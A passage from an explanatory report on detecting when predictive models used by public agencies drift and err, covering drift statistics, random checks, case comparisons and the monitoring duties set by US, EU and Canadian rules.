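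New rulers might also buy a replacement model. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. These imports coincide with broader declines in the quality of institutions, though that doesn't prove that the technology causes the decline. A system that matches faces to photographs might work fairly well in another country, but software that judges whether behaviour is suspicious has learned what was normal somewhere else. Leaked documents described by Law show that human analysts review the alerts from Chinese systems sold abroad and adjust their sensitivity. A government that had dismissed its experienced analysts would struggle to do this.

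The outcome could also be better. If a coup removes a very repressive ruler, people may speak more freely for a time, which could make new data more accurate than the old. New rulers also need money to pay soldiers and civil servants, so they have a strong reason to keep the people who count tax revenue. An empty treasury would reveal a failing tax model within months, even if officials reported otherwise.

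Errors in poverty predictions are easier to overlook, because a family that wrongly loses its benefit doesn't cause a shortfall in the government's accounts. Afghanistan's poverty estimates since the 2021 change of regime, for example, still depend on a model trained on earlier data.

Accurate information about public opinion would be the hardest to recover. Random audits could still expose errors in a tax model, because auditors can compare a return with bank records. A random opinion survey would reach people the police model ignores, but choosing people at random does not make them less afraid, and frightened people may give the same false answer as everyone else.

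## Which warning signals work: the cases compared

In most of the eight cases, evidence of the error came from a source outside the model, such as a count of doctor visits, tax records, a household survey or a published law. The table compares what changed, what could have revealed the change, and how long a correction took.

| Case | What changed | How fast | Signal available | Who saw it | Time to correction |
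|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | How people searched for flu | Months | Weekly official count of doctor visits | Outside researchers and journalists | About 2 years |
| Sepsis alert, Michigan | A new virus caused many more fevers | Weeks | Number of alerts | Nurses | 3 to 4 weeks |
| US job estimates | The balance of new and closing firms | Weeks in 2020, more slowly later | Tax records | The statistics agency | 22 months for the March 2024 error |
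| US tax audit scores | The kinds of error on returns | Years | Random audits, when the IRS ran them | The IRS and congressional auditors | 13 years |
| Arrest predictions, Chicago | Crime and policing | About a generation | Later arrest records | Researchers | No court used the models |
| Poverty scores | Households' size, possessions and income | Years, or weeks in a crisis | Repeat surveys of consumption | Researchers | Usually 5 to 8 years |
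| New York City chatbot | The minimum wage | Overnight | The published law | Journalists | Unknown; the city closed the chatbot 2 years later |
| Censorship model, China | What people dared to write | Days or weeks in a crisis | Uncensored posts from abroad | A researcher | Unknown |

A warning signal did not always lead to a correction. Google left a public discrepancy uncorrected for about two years, while Michigan's hospital acted within weeks on weaker evidence. This is probably because of who was harmed and whom they could tell. The hospital's nurses lost time to every alert and could report to a committee with the power to switch the model off. A family that wrongly loses a benefit is harmed much more, but it can't see that thousands of other families are in the same position.

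Somebody noticed a problem in each of the eight cases, so the cases can't show how often a signal misses one. Arithmetic and controlled tests are a better guide. The next table ranks the main signals, starting with those that can detect the least.

| Signal | Errors from a new mix of cases | Errors from a new link between facts and outcome | Errors among people nobody selected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
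| Changes in inputs, scores or number of alerts | Detects the new mix, but not whether it matters | Only if the inputs change too | No | Days |
| The model's own confidence | Yes, roughly | No | No | Days |
| Complaints, overrides and appeals | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Weeks to months |
| Outcomes of selected cases | Yes, among those cases | Yes, among those cases | No | As long as the outcome takes |
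| An independent total | If the total is wrong | If the total is wrong | Yes, but not which people | Weeks to years |
| Random checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | As long as the outcome takes |

### Changes in inputs

A bank may wait a year to learn whether a new borrower defaults. In the meantime, it can check whether new applicants resemble the people in the data behind its model. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts people into bands, by the model's score or by an input such as age, and compares each band's old share of people, e, with its new share, a:

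PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Suppose a model's low, medium and high risk bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of people at launch and now hold 40%, 30% and 30%. The low band adds −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 to the population stability index, the medium band adds nothing, and the high band adds 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041, for a total of 0.063. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 means the population is stable and a value over 0.25 means a major shift. Yet the high-risk group has grown by half, so an agency that investigates everyone in it now has 3,000 cases per 10,000 people instead of 2,000.

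Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically. One problem is that a fixed threshold does not adjust for the number of cases. With ten equal bands and only 100 new cases, chance alone pushes the index above 0.1 more than a third of the time. A significance test, however, is too sensitive when there are many cases. With a million cases, an index of 0.0001 would be statistically significant, although a shift that small rarely matters.

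The index can't detect pure concept drift. If the same kinds of people apply but the true risk doubles in every band, a still equals e in each band, so ln(a/e) and the index are both zero.

*Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk* (Forrest and Djurovic, 2025) gives an example with 3,300 borrowers in six groups. In one version, a group with almost no defaults grows from 1,000 people to 6,010. The index rises to 0.75, three times the level for a major shift, but refitting the model to the new data leaves its weights almost unchanged. In another version, the mix of groups hardly changes and the index is only 0.005, but the default rate in one group jumps from 5% to 33%, and refitting cuts the weight on one fact from 2.25 to 0.23. Forrest and Djurovic chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, so the example doesn't show how often the index is misleading.

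In a larger test, Solozobov trained a fraud model on one month of online payments and altered the next five months in known ways (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026). A monitor that combined inputs, scores and the model's confidence detected noise added to the inputs in all five months, but it detected nothing in any month when Solozobov changed only which payments counted as fraud.

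The zero was inevitable, because nothing the monitor used had changed. The five out of five overstates how well the monitor would work in practice, because Solozobov compared each altered month with an unaltered copy of the same month, which a real agency would not have. The monitor's score for the altered first month was 0.653, higher than the 0.607 for the unaltered second month. An agency that saw only the altered data could easily have mistaken the first month for a normal one.

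### Scores and alerts

An analyst can also apply the index to the model's scores. This gives more weight to the inputs that most affect the scores, but changes in different inputs can cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a population in which a change in one characteristic raises applicants' predicted risk and a change in another lowers it, so the average stays the same. An agency therefore needs to check individual inputs as well as the average score.

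Checks on a model's inputs or explanations may miss a rise in errors. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added noise to a well-known US dataset of defendants. A detector that examined one input at a time missed a subtle change in age, although the change led the model to wrongly classify more people as high risk. They also found that software that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction could give the same results while false positives rose sharply for protected groups. A public body that publishes the same main reasons for its model's decisions every year therefore can't conclude that the decisions are as accurate as before.

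The number of alerts is a useful warning signal only if it can change. A hospital alert with a fixed threshold goes off more often when more patients have high scores. But a tax agency that always audits the top 2% of returns will select the same share every year, whatever taxpayers do. It should instead record the lowest score among the returns it selects. If that score drops from 70 to 50, either the returns or the data feed has changed.

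### The model's own confidence

Many models give a probability with each prediction, and an agency can use these probabilities to estimate accuracy before any outcomes arrive. If sᵢ is the stated chance that prediction i is right, the estimate for n predictions is the average:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ

Suppose a tax model flags 1,000 returns and gives each an 80% chance of containing an error. If that figure is right, the agency can tell without auditing anyone that about 800 of the flags are correct. If the model gives half of next year's flagged returns a 60% chance and the other half 80%, the estimated share of correct flags drops to 70%.

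*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this estimate is correct on average if the model stays calibrated. The paper also tests the estimate on simulated predictions that were calibrated by design. As the share of harder cases grew, true accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%, and the estimates followed it on average, even in batches of 100.

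Real models often lose calibration when the mix of cases changes. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, offer a repair. They train a second model to tell old cases from new ones. If it gives an old case a probability h of being new, that case gets the weight

w = (number of old cases / number of new cases) × h/(1 − h)

Old cases that look like today's therefore count for more. The method recalibrates the original model on these weighted cases, whose outcomes are known, and then averages the model's confidence on the new cases. In tests on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models from US census data, the method gave better estimates than any rival method on three measures of accuracy.

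Both methods fail when the link between facts and outcomes changes. Suppose a new law makes a deduction legal, so the true chance of an error on each of 1,000 flagged returns falls from 80% to 50%. The returns look the same, so the model still gives each one an 80% chance of error, and the agency expects 800 correct flags when there are only 500. More data from before the change won't help, because those outcomes reflect the old law. Białek and colleagues also don't guarantee their method for new cases unlike any of the old ones.

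If a second model trained on recent outcomes disagrees with the old one about many people, the link between the inputs and the outcome may have changed. Solozobov warns, however, that two models trained on the same biased data can agree and both be wrong.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, the simplest check is to compare predicted and actual rates separately for each group. Suppose a model gives everyone in two groups of 5,000 people a 10% risk, so it predicts 500 events in each. If 700 occur in one group and 300 in the other, the predicted total is right, but the prediction for each group is wrong.

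Comparing the model with a very simple rule also helps, such as using last week's official number as the prediction in the flu case. For a yes-or-no outcome, the rule can predict the latest overall rate for everyone. The Brier score is a common way to score such predictions. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower is better. The table applies it to the earlier example of 10,000 people, where a model predicts 40% for one group and 10% for the other, and then both true rates halve.

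| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Everyone gets the overall rate | 0.134 | 0.074 |
| Model after recalibration | 0.120 | 0.070 |

The model's score improved from 0.120 to 0.080 because rare events are easier to predict. An agency that watched only this score would think its model had got better. Comparing the model with the simple rule of giving everyone the same 8% shows that the model now does worse. It still ranks people usefully, and recalibrating it would restore its lead.

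A modest rise in errors can look like bad luck in any single month. The cumulative sum from the hospital section solves this problem, and there is a simpler version that an official could run in a spreadsheet:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is the number of errors that checkers find in month t, m is the number they normally find, and k is a slack that keeps ordinary variation from building up. S starts at zero and never goes below it, so a run of months with few errors can't hide a later rise. When S exceeds a limit h, the agency investigates. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) explains that k is usually set to half the rise that needs to be detected quickly, and that a higher h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones.

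Suppose an agency checks 100 random decisions a month and normally finds 5 errors. It wants to detect a rise to 8, so it sets k at 1.5, half the increase, and it sets h at 8.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| S | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 8 | 10.5 |

S passes the limit in month 6. A common rule, which flags a single month three standard deviations above normal, would have missed this rise because it needed 12 errors in one month. With the settings used for S, an agency would detect a rise to 8% after about six months on average, and false alarms would be decades apart.

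This version treats all errors alike. Franck and colleagues designed one for models that give each person a different risk. To look for a doubling of the odds, they compare the predicted risk p with the risk g that doubled odds would imply:

g = 2p / (2p + 1 − p)

The sum changes by ln(g/p) if the event happens and by ln((1 − g)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Unexpected outcomes move the sum most. For someone with a predicted risk of 10%, g is 18%, so an event adds 0.60 and a non-event subtracts 0.10. For someone with a predicted risk of 80%, an event adds 0.11 and a non-event subtracts 0.59.

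In simulations, well-calibrated predictions set off a false alarm after 234 outcomes on average. When the true odds were double the predicted odds, the alarm came after 37. Most agencies could expect worse results, because the simulated risks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. When an outcome affects 5% of people, each case gives less information, so detecting a change takes longer.

An agency can also use a cumulative sum to track unequal treatment. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applies it to the gap in positive prediction rates between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Each period, the sum grows by the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.11, and an alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 0.1. A steady gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 each period and triggers the alarm in the third. The method needs no outcome data, so it can show that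 groups are drifting apart but not whether the predictions for either are wrong. Narla tested it only on simulated shifts. Narla also found that very small groups can distort the measured gap, so an agency should set a minimum group size.

### How many random checks

Suppose a model's decisions are wrong 5% of the time, and the agency wants to know if the rate rises to 8%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The standard formula gives the number of random checks:

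n = (1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92))² / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 383

The constant 1.645 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The total number of decisions hardly affects how many checks are needed, so 383 are enough for a city that makes 50,000 decisions a year or a country that makes 50 million.

Such samples are not enough to protect minorities. If a group makes up 5% of the population, the sample will include only about 19 of its members. At the normal error rate, about one of those 19 decisions would be wrong. Chance alone would produce three or more errors about 7% of the time, so the agency would need to see at least four to conclude, at the 5% significance level, that the group's error rate was above normal. It would have an 80% chance of seeing four or more only if the group's true error rate reached about 27%, more than five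 times the normal rate.

A simple random sample would have to include about 7,660 people to contain 383 from this group. The agency could check far fewer people by drawing a separate random sample of 383 from the group and weighting the results by the group's true size, as the IRS does with its groups of taxpayers. Waiting for cases to build up is rarely practical. At 100 random checks a month, the agency would see five members of the group and need more than six years to reach 383.

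The calculation also assumes that checkers find every error. If they find only half, the rates they see are 2.5% and 4%, and the agency needs about 790 checks instead of 383.

### False alarms and harmless drift

Suppose a state tests 50 models every month, or 600 tests a year, and in 12 of those tests the model has deteriorated. If the test detects 80% of real problems and gives a false alarm for 5% of sound models, the state gets about 10 real alarms and 29 false ones a year. Because about three in four alarms are false, officials may stop investigating them.

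Testing many inputs makes false alarms more likely. If an agency tests 50 stable inputs separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. It can test each input at the 0.1% level instead, but then it will miss more small shifts.

Other alarms correctly detect a shift in the data but don't show how much harm it does. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) simulated shifts in one group of patients at a time. Large shifts in some age groups reduced the share of cancers the model found, though only slightly in one dataset. Conversely, a change in how an agency records a fact can do damage even when nobody behaves differently. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender looks up the whole population for a marketing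 campaign, everyone gains an enquiry and many people appear riskier than they are.

An alarm alone doesn't tell officials what kind of change set it off. Leest and colleagues describe a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. Visits from younger users suddenly drop. The cause could be an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless, a competitor's sale, which means the model needs retraining, or a fault in the data, which needs repair. To find out, someone has to compare the date of the drop with the dates of campaigns, sales and software changes. Leest and colleagues found that engineers often record their monitoring rules only in chat messages or personal notes. A public agency whose engineers do the same will lose the explanation when they leave.

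Researchers have tried to build alarms that ignore harmless drift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a detector for large pre-trained models that make predictions from tables. A test for shift alone correctly raised no alarm on only 50% of harmless shifts. Also requiring a drop in the model's confidence raised this to 83%, while the share of harmful shifts detected fell only from 80% to 77%. For an agency with little time for investigations, the reduction in false alarms is worth the slightly lower detection rate. But in one dataset of bank customers, the model's confidence fell sharply under a harmless shift, and the detector correctly raised no alarm only 23% of the time. The extra condition also makes the detector more likely to miss a model that is confidently wrong.

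Some tests measure harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes an alarm that goes off only when the model's error exceeds its normal level by more than a set tolerance. The agency must therefore decide in advance how much extra error it will accept. This is a policy question, because an additional 1% of wrong decisions may be tolerable in a reminder service but not in detention.

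An alarm need not lead to retraining. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 to study a rule for when to update a model. The rule left the model unchanged when the data had shifted little, recalibrated it when the shift was moderate and its predicted rates were off, and retrained it only when the shift was severe. This cost about 73% less than retraining every year, and the model ranked borrowers only slightly less well. The saving is probably overstated, because they assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration and chose the rule's thresholds using the same years on which they tested it.

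### Outcomes that arrive late

To detect an error, an agency has to wait for each outcome, and then for enough outcomes to rule out chance. If outcomes take a year and the cumulative sum takes another six months to detect the error, the agency learns of the problem after 18 months.

Published tests often leave out part of this delay. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested two monitoring tools on satellite images and reported their speeds without counting the time needed to collect the images. Both tools generally detected more shifts when they examined more images at once, though the improvement varied a lot between models and types of shift. A satellite may take thousands of images a day, but a small court may need months to collect a few hundred cases.

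Early outcomes can provide a warning before the final figures are in. Suppose a model predicts that 20% of people will be rearrested within two years, and in the past a quarter of those arrests came in the first six months. Among 1,000 people, the agency should see about 50 arrests in the first six months. If it sees 75, far more than chance would explain, it has a warning 18 months early. But police may simply be making the same arrests sooner. Solozobov notes that this method assumes stable timing, and that the cases resolved first may not be typical of the rest.

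A random check doesn't always have to wait. An expert can compare a benefit decision with the rules the day after the agency makes it. But this works only for errors of fact or law, because nobody can check a prediction about next year until next year.

### Numbers an agency can flatter

An agency that reports on its own model can make the results look good in many ways, some of which require no bad intent. In its no-change rate, the IRS counted audits as successful when the person never replied, and New York City in effect counted users as satisfied if they didn't rate its chatbot.

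The choice of baseline can have the same effect. Suppose the high-risk share from the earlier example grows by half a percentage point a month, from 20% to 30% over 20 months, while the low-risk share falls at the same rate. The stability index never rises much above 0.0002 if each month is compared with the previous one, but it reaches 0.063 if the comparison is with launch. Franck and colleagues point out that drift detection methods often set m, the normal level in the cumulative sum, to the average of all results so far, while quality engineers usually fix it in advance. A running average gradually rises as errors increase, which hides part of the increase. An agency can also reset the baseline every time it retrains the model, so that earlier drift is left out of the comparison for each new version.

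Fixing m, k and h before the first results arrive removes much of this freedom. Someone outside the team that runs the model should draw the random sample, and the agency should publish how many checks it didn't complete, since any of those could have revealed an error.

Appeal results are harder for the agency to make look good, because a tribunal or reviewer decides them, but they are a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 benefit claims and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. If 200 people appeal and 100 win, half of the appeals succeed, although only 10% of the refusals were wrong. The next year, wrong refusals double to 2,000, but a shorter deadline halves the number of appeals to 100, of which 50 succeed. The success rate is the same and the agency has lost fewer cases, although its model is much worse.

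People also don't appeal against mistakes in their favour, so appeals won't reveal the tax evaders a model missed. The reasons for successful appeals are more useful than the rate. If 12 people in one month win because the software misread the same new type of payslip, the agency has found a specific fault that no accuracy figure would have identified. Staff overrides can be useful in the same way. Solozobov warns that complaints and overrides also rise and fall with staffing and policy, so officials need to read the cases as well as count them.

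### A minimal monitoring set for a state

No single signal covers every kind of error, but the following small set would have given some warning in most of the eight cases.

| Check | How often | If something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible values, shares of people in each score band, number and share of alerts | Weekly | Look for a broken data feed or a change in forms or rules, then order extra random checks |
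| 100 random decisions, including people the model didn't select, with a cumulative sum | Monthly | Find the cause, and pause the model if people are being harmed |
| Separate random samples of small groups | Yearly | Correct the affected decisions, then recalibrate or retrain |
| Predicted and actual rates by group, compared with a simple rule | Whenever outcomes arrive | Recalibrate if only the levels are wrong, retrain if the ranking is |
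| Reasons for overrides, complaints and successful appeals | Monthly | Look for similar cases that nobody reported |

The weekly checks can't show whether a model is accurate, but they cost almost nothing and can reveal a broken feed before it affects many people. The random checks are the most important item in the set, and the one officials should choose if they can afford only one.

The agency can make these comparisons only if it keeps every prediction with its date and model version, a copy of the original model, and the accuracy measured at launch. It also needs a named person who can pause the model and who doesn't depend on its success. The state should keep paying for any existing independent count, such as the CDC's count of doctor visits, even when the model seems to make it unnecessary.

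The staff time needed for random checks depends on the type of decision. An agency that makes 100 checks a month makes 1,200 a year. If an expert can check a benefit decision in an hour, these take less than one full-time post. At the 43 hours that a US revenue agent spent on a random audit, they would take about 24 staff years. That would be a large burden for a small tax agency, which could check fewer returns and accept that it will detect only larger errors.

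The check also differs by case. Checking a tax return takes a full audit, and checking a poverty score takes a long interview about what the household consumes. For a chatbot, a lawyer can compare a randomly chosen answer with current law. For a sepsis alert, a doctor can review the records of randomly chosen patients, including those who never triggered it, though treatment will have changed some of the outcomes.

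Courts have the hardest problem because they can't observe what the people they detain would have done if released. They can check a random sample of files for factual errors and compare predicted with actual outcome rates at each risk score among the people they release. If a court releases nobody above a certain score, it could begin to test the predictions there by releasing some people just above that score under supervision and recording how many return to court.

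## What the law requires agencies to monitor, and what they do

Federal agencies in the United States and Canada have to monitor the AI models used in important decisions. Similar duties begin in the European Union in December 2027. None of the three sets of rules specifies how often an agency must check its models or requires the checks to include randomly chosen cases.

| | US federal agencies | EU AI Act | Canadian federal departments |
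|---|---|---|---|
| Who must look | The agency | The supplier and the public body that uses the system | The department |
| How often | Periodically | Throughout the system's life | On a schedule the department sets |
| At what | Performance, security, legal rights, changes in context or data | Performance and continued compliance | Unintended outcomes and compliance with the law |
| After a bad result | Fix the AI or stop using it | Correct or withdraw it, suspend its use if it poses a risk, tell the authorities | The monitoring clause sets no specific step |
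| Applies from | April 2026 | December 2027, or August 2030 for many older public systems | 2020 |

### The US memorandum

The US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that is usually called M-25-21. It requires agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Simple statistical models count as AI under the memo, but software that only follows rules written by people does not.

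Agencies must test high-impact AI and have people review it periodically "where feasible". They must design this monitoring to detect, among other things, changes to "the context of use or associated data". This wording is close to a definition of distribution shift, but an agency could track only its model's inputs and still believe it had complied.

If a model is not performing "at an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to stop using it until it complies again. The memo lets each agency decide what level is appropriate. In its 2021 accountability framework for AI, GAO, Congress's audit office, advises agencies to decide how much drift they will accept and to record what their monitoring finds and what they do about it. For example, a benefits office could decide in advance to investigate if the error rate found in random checks rises from 5% to 8%, and to pause the model at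 12%. The framework is guidance, so it does not legally require agencies to set a limit.

Two exceptions weaken the memo's monitoring duty. An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, and must renew the waiver every year. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them.

The memo applies only to the federal government, so it doesn't cover New York City's chatbot or courts, or the University of Michigan's hospital. It covers the federal prisons' risk score, because predicting reoffending is on its list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Detecting fraud in government services is also on the list, but choosing tax returns to audit is not. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a person who receives a wrong decision can't use it to make an agency check its model.

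### Later dates in Europe

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how it performs for as long as it is in use. Article 26 requires the public body that uses the system to monitor it according to the supplier's instructions. If the body has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the regulator. If the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy, the supplier must correct, disable or withdraw it.

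The supplier understands the model, but the public body has the records of what happened to people. If a city never finds out which of its refusals were wrong, it can't tell the supplier, who can then analyse only inputs, scores and complaints. A city that builds its own model has both sets of duties, so the same organisation holds the model and the outcome records.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A benefits agency that installs a model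 in November 2027 and leaves it alone could run it for more than two and a half years before the Act's monitoring duties apply. Significantly changing the design would end the exemption early, which gives the agency a reason to postpone repairs.

The Act had also required the European Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The new regulation replaces the template with guidance, due on 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin. Until then, suppliers have to guess how much monitoring will be enough.

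The Act's preamble states that AI for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI, so these articles might not require a European tax authority to monitor its equivalent of the IRS's scoring formulas.

### Canada's schedule

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to monitor the outcomes of automated decision systems "on a scheduled basis". Monitoring outcomes is more useful than monitoring inputs, but this wording sets no minimum frequency, so a department could meet it by checking every five years.

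Departments must also publish an impact assessment that places each system on one of four levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, they must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The tool does not list changes in society as a trigger, so a department could leave the assessment of an unchanged model doing the same job until the next scheduled review, even in a pandemic.

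The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that each department submit a summary of how a system is fair and effective, approved by a senior official in the department, before putting the system into use. That would make someone answerable for the launch, but a summary written before launch can't show how accurate the system is three years later.

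### What US agencies did by the deadline

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the memo's practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the monitoring was still being developed. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among the agencies that had posted no update.

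Some agencies avoided the duty by classifying tools as not high-impact. The Department of Energy reclassified two office assistants this way, which may well be right, since a tool that drafts emails rarely affects anyone's rights. A case at the Small Business Administration is harder to defend. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reports that managers there said a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans wasn't high-impact, although the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The agency's inspector general disagreed, and also found that the pilot was missing from the agency's inventory.

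The phrase "principal basis" makes such disputes likely. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI and labelled 12% of them, or roughly 430, as high-impact. They decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although the memo presumes they are, often arguing that the AI's output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all. The phrase is hard to apply to an audit model, for example, because a person makes the final decision on every case the model selects but never sees the people it gives low scores.

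The inventories wouldn't reveal a failing model even if every agency completed them. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes a multiple-choice question about whether a process for ongoing monitoring exists, but no question about when the agency last measured the model's accuracy or what it found. An agency whose model's error rate had doubled could give the same answer as one whose model had not become less accurate.

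The First Step Act, a narrower law, gave Congress more information. It requires yearly public reviews of the federal prisons' risk score, which have found errors that a yes-or-no answer would not have shown.

### Choosing benefit claims to review in Britain

In November 2026 a UK minister told Parliament that the government does not centrally track which AI models departments use. If a supplier's update made a model worse, the centre of government would have no list of which departments to warn.

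The same month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model to choose which claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, staff should review. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a claim selected for one of these checks, called Targeted Case Reviews, may turn out to involve an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. The department said staff would make all the decisions. This protects people from losing benefits automatically, but it doesn't test whether the model picks the right claims.

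A few weeks earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by characteristics such as sex and race. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The reply gave no rates. That statement would still be true if a model chose claims for review and staff then decided whether to suspect fraud. The department also pointed out that benefit fraud had fallen to 2.2%, from a peak of 3.0% in 2021–22, but a national rate can fall for many reasons and can't show whether a particular model works.

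DWP does not seem to have published a comparison of the model's choices with randomly chosen claims. This should take fairly little extra work, because the department already reviews a random sample of claims every year to estimate fraud and error nationally. Suppose staff review 1,000 claims chosen by the model and 1,000 chosen at random. In the first year they find errors in 300 of the model's choices and 150 of the random ones, so the model does twice as well as chance. The next year they find errors in 300 and 250. If the department looked only at the model's choices, it would see a steady success rate of 30% and miss that the model's advantage over chance had shrunk from 2 times to 1.2 times.

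### Amsterdam's test on live applications

Amsterdam made a more thorough attempt to test a model before relying on it. The city wanted software to choose which welfare applications to investigate, which its caseworkers did by judgement. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described the project in a joint investigation published in June 2025.

The model, called Smart Check, used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, but not nationality, sex or age. The city trained it on the results of past investigations. Tests on historical data showed that it wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers then changed how much each case counted in training, which largely removed the difference on the historical data.

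In 2023 the city tried the model on new applications for about three months. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, and now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city had wanted a system fairer and more accurate than its caseworkers, and it ended the project that November.

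This probably wasn't drift over time, because society had hardly had time to change. A more likely cause is that the people investigated in the past were not typical of new applicants. Suppose a model wrongly flags 50% of honest people with unusual files and 10% of those with ordinary ones. If half of the honest people in each nationality group in the training data have unusual files, the model wrongly flags 30% of each group and appears fair. But if, among all new honest applicants, 30% of Dutch nationals and 10% of foreigners have unusual files, the same model wrongly flags 22% of the Dutch nationals and 14% of the foreigners. Chance may also have contributed, since a three-month trial produces few wrongly flagged people in each group.

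Amsterdam could see the problem during its pilot because it measured errors on live cases and compared the model with caseworkers. The US exempts pilots from the minimum practices, although agencies must still apply them "where practicable". A fraud model that failed as Smart Check did might therefore reach full use in the US before anyone had a firm duty to measure its errors.

### Reasons not to look

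An agency pays for monitoring, but its mistakes mostly harm other people. If the error rate rises from 5% to 8% in an agency that makes 50,000 decisions a year, 1,500 more people a year get a wrong decision. Some lose a benefit and others get money they shouldn't, but the agency's running costs barely change. The agency would have to pay for the 1,200 random checks that could reveal the rise from its staff budget.

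Measuring a model's errors can also embarrass the agency that uses it. Amsterdam spent years on Smart Check, let outsiders examine it, and became an example of a failed AI project. A city that had installed a similar model without a trial might have had no bad results to report. OMB's guidance forbids agencies to leave an AI use out of the public inventory to conceal errors or prevent embarrassment, but this rule does not reveal errors that an agency never measured.

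Suppliers often treat their models' code and training data as trade secrets, which gives agencies another excuse not to monitor them. Secrecy can hide the cause of an error, as with Google's unpublished flu searches, but an agency can still detect the error by comparing predictions with outcomes. Under Vought's memorandum, an agency without access to the code must test a system before launch by either submitting cases and observing the answers or giving the supplier test data and receiving the results. The first method is better, since the second leaves suppliers to test their own products. The memorandum only encourages agencies to consider contract terms on monitoring, so an agency may find out after signing that it has no right to keep the scores it needs.

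### The case for lighter duties

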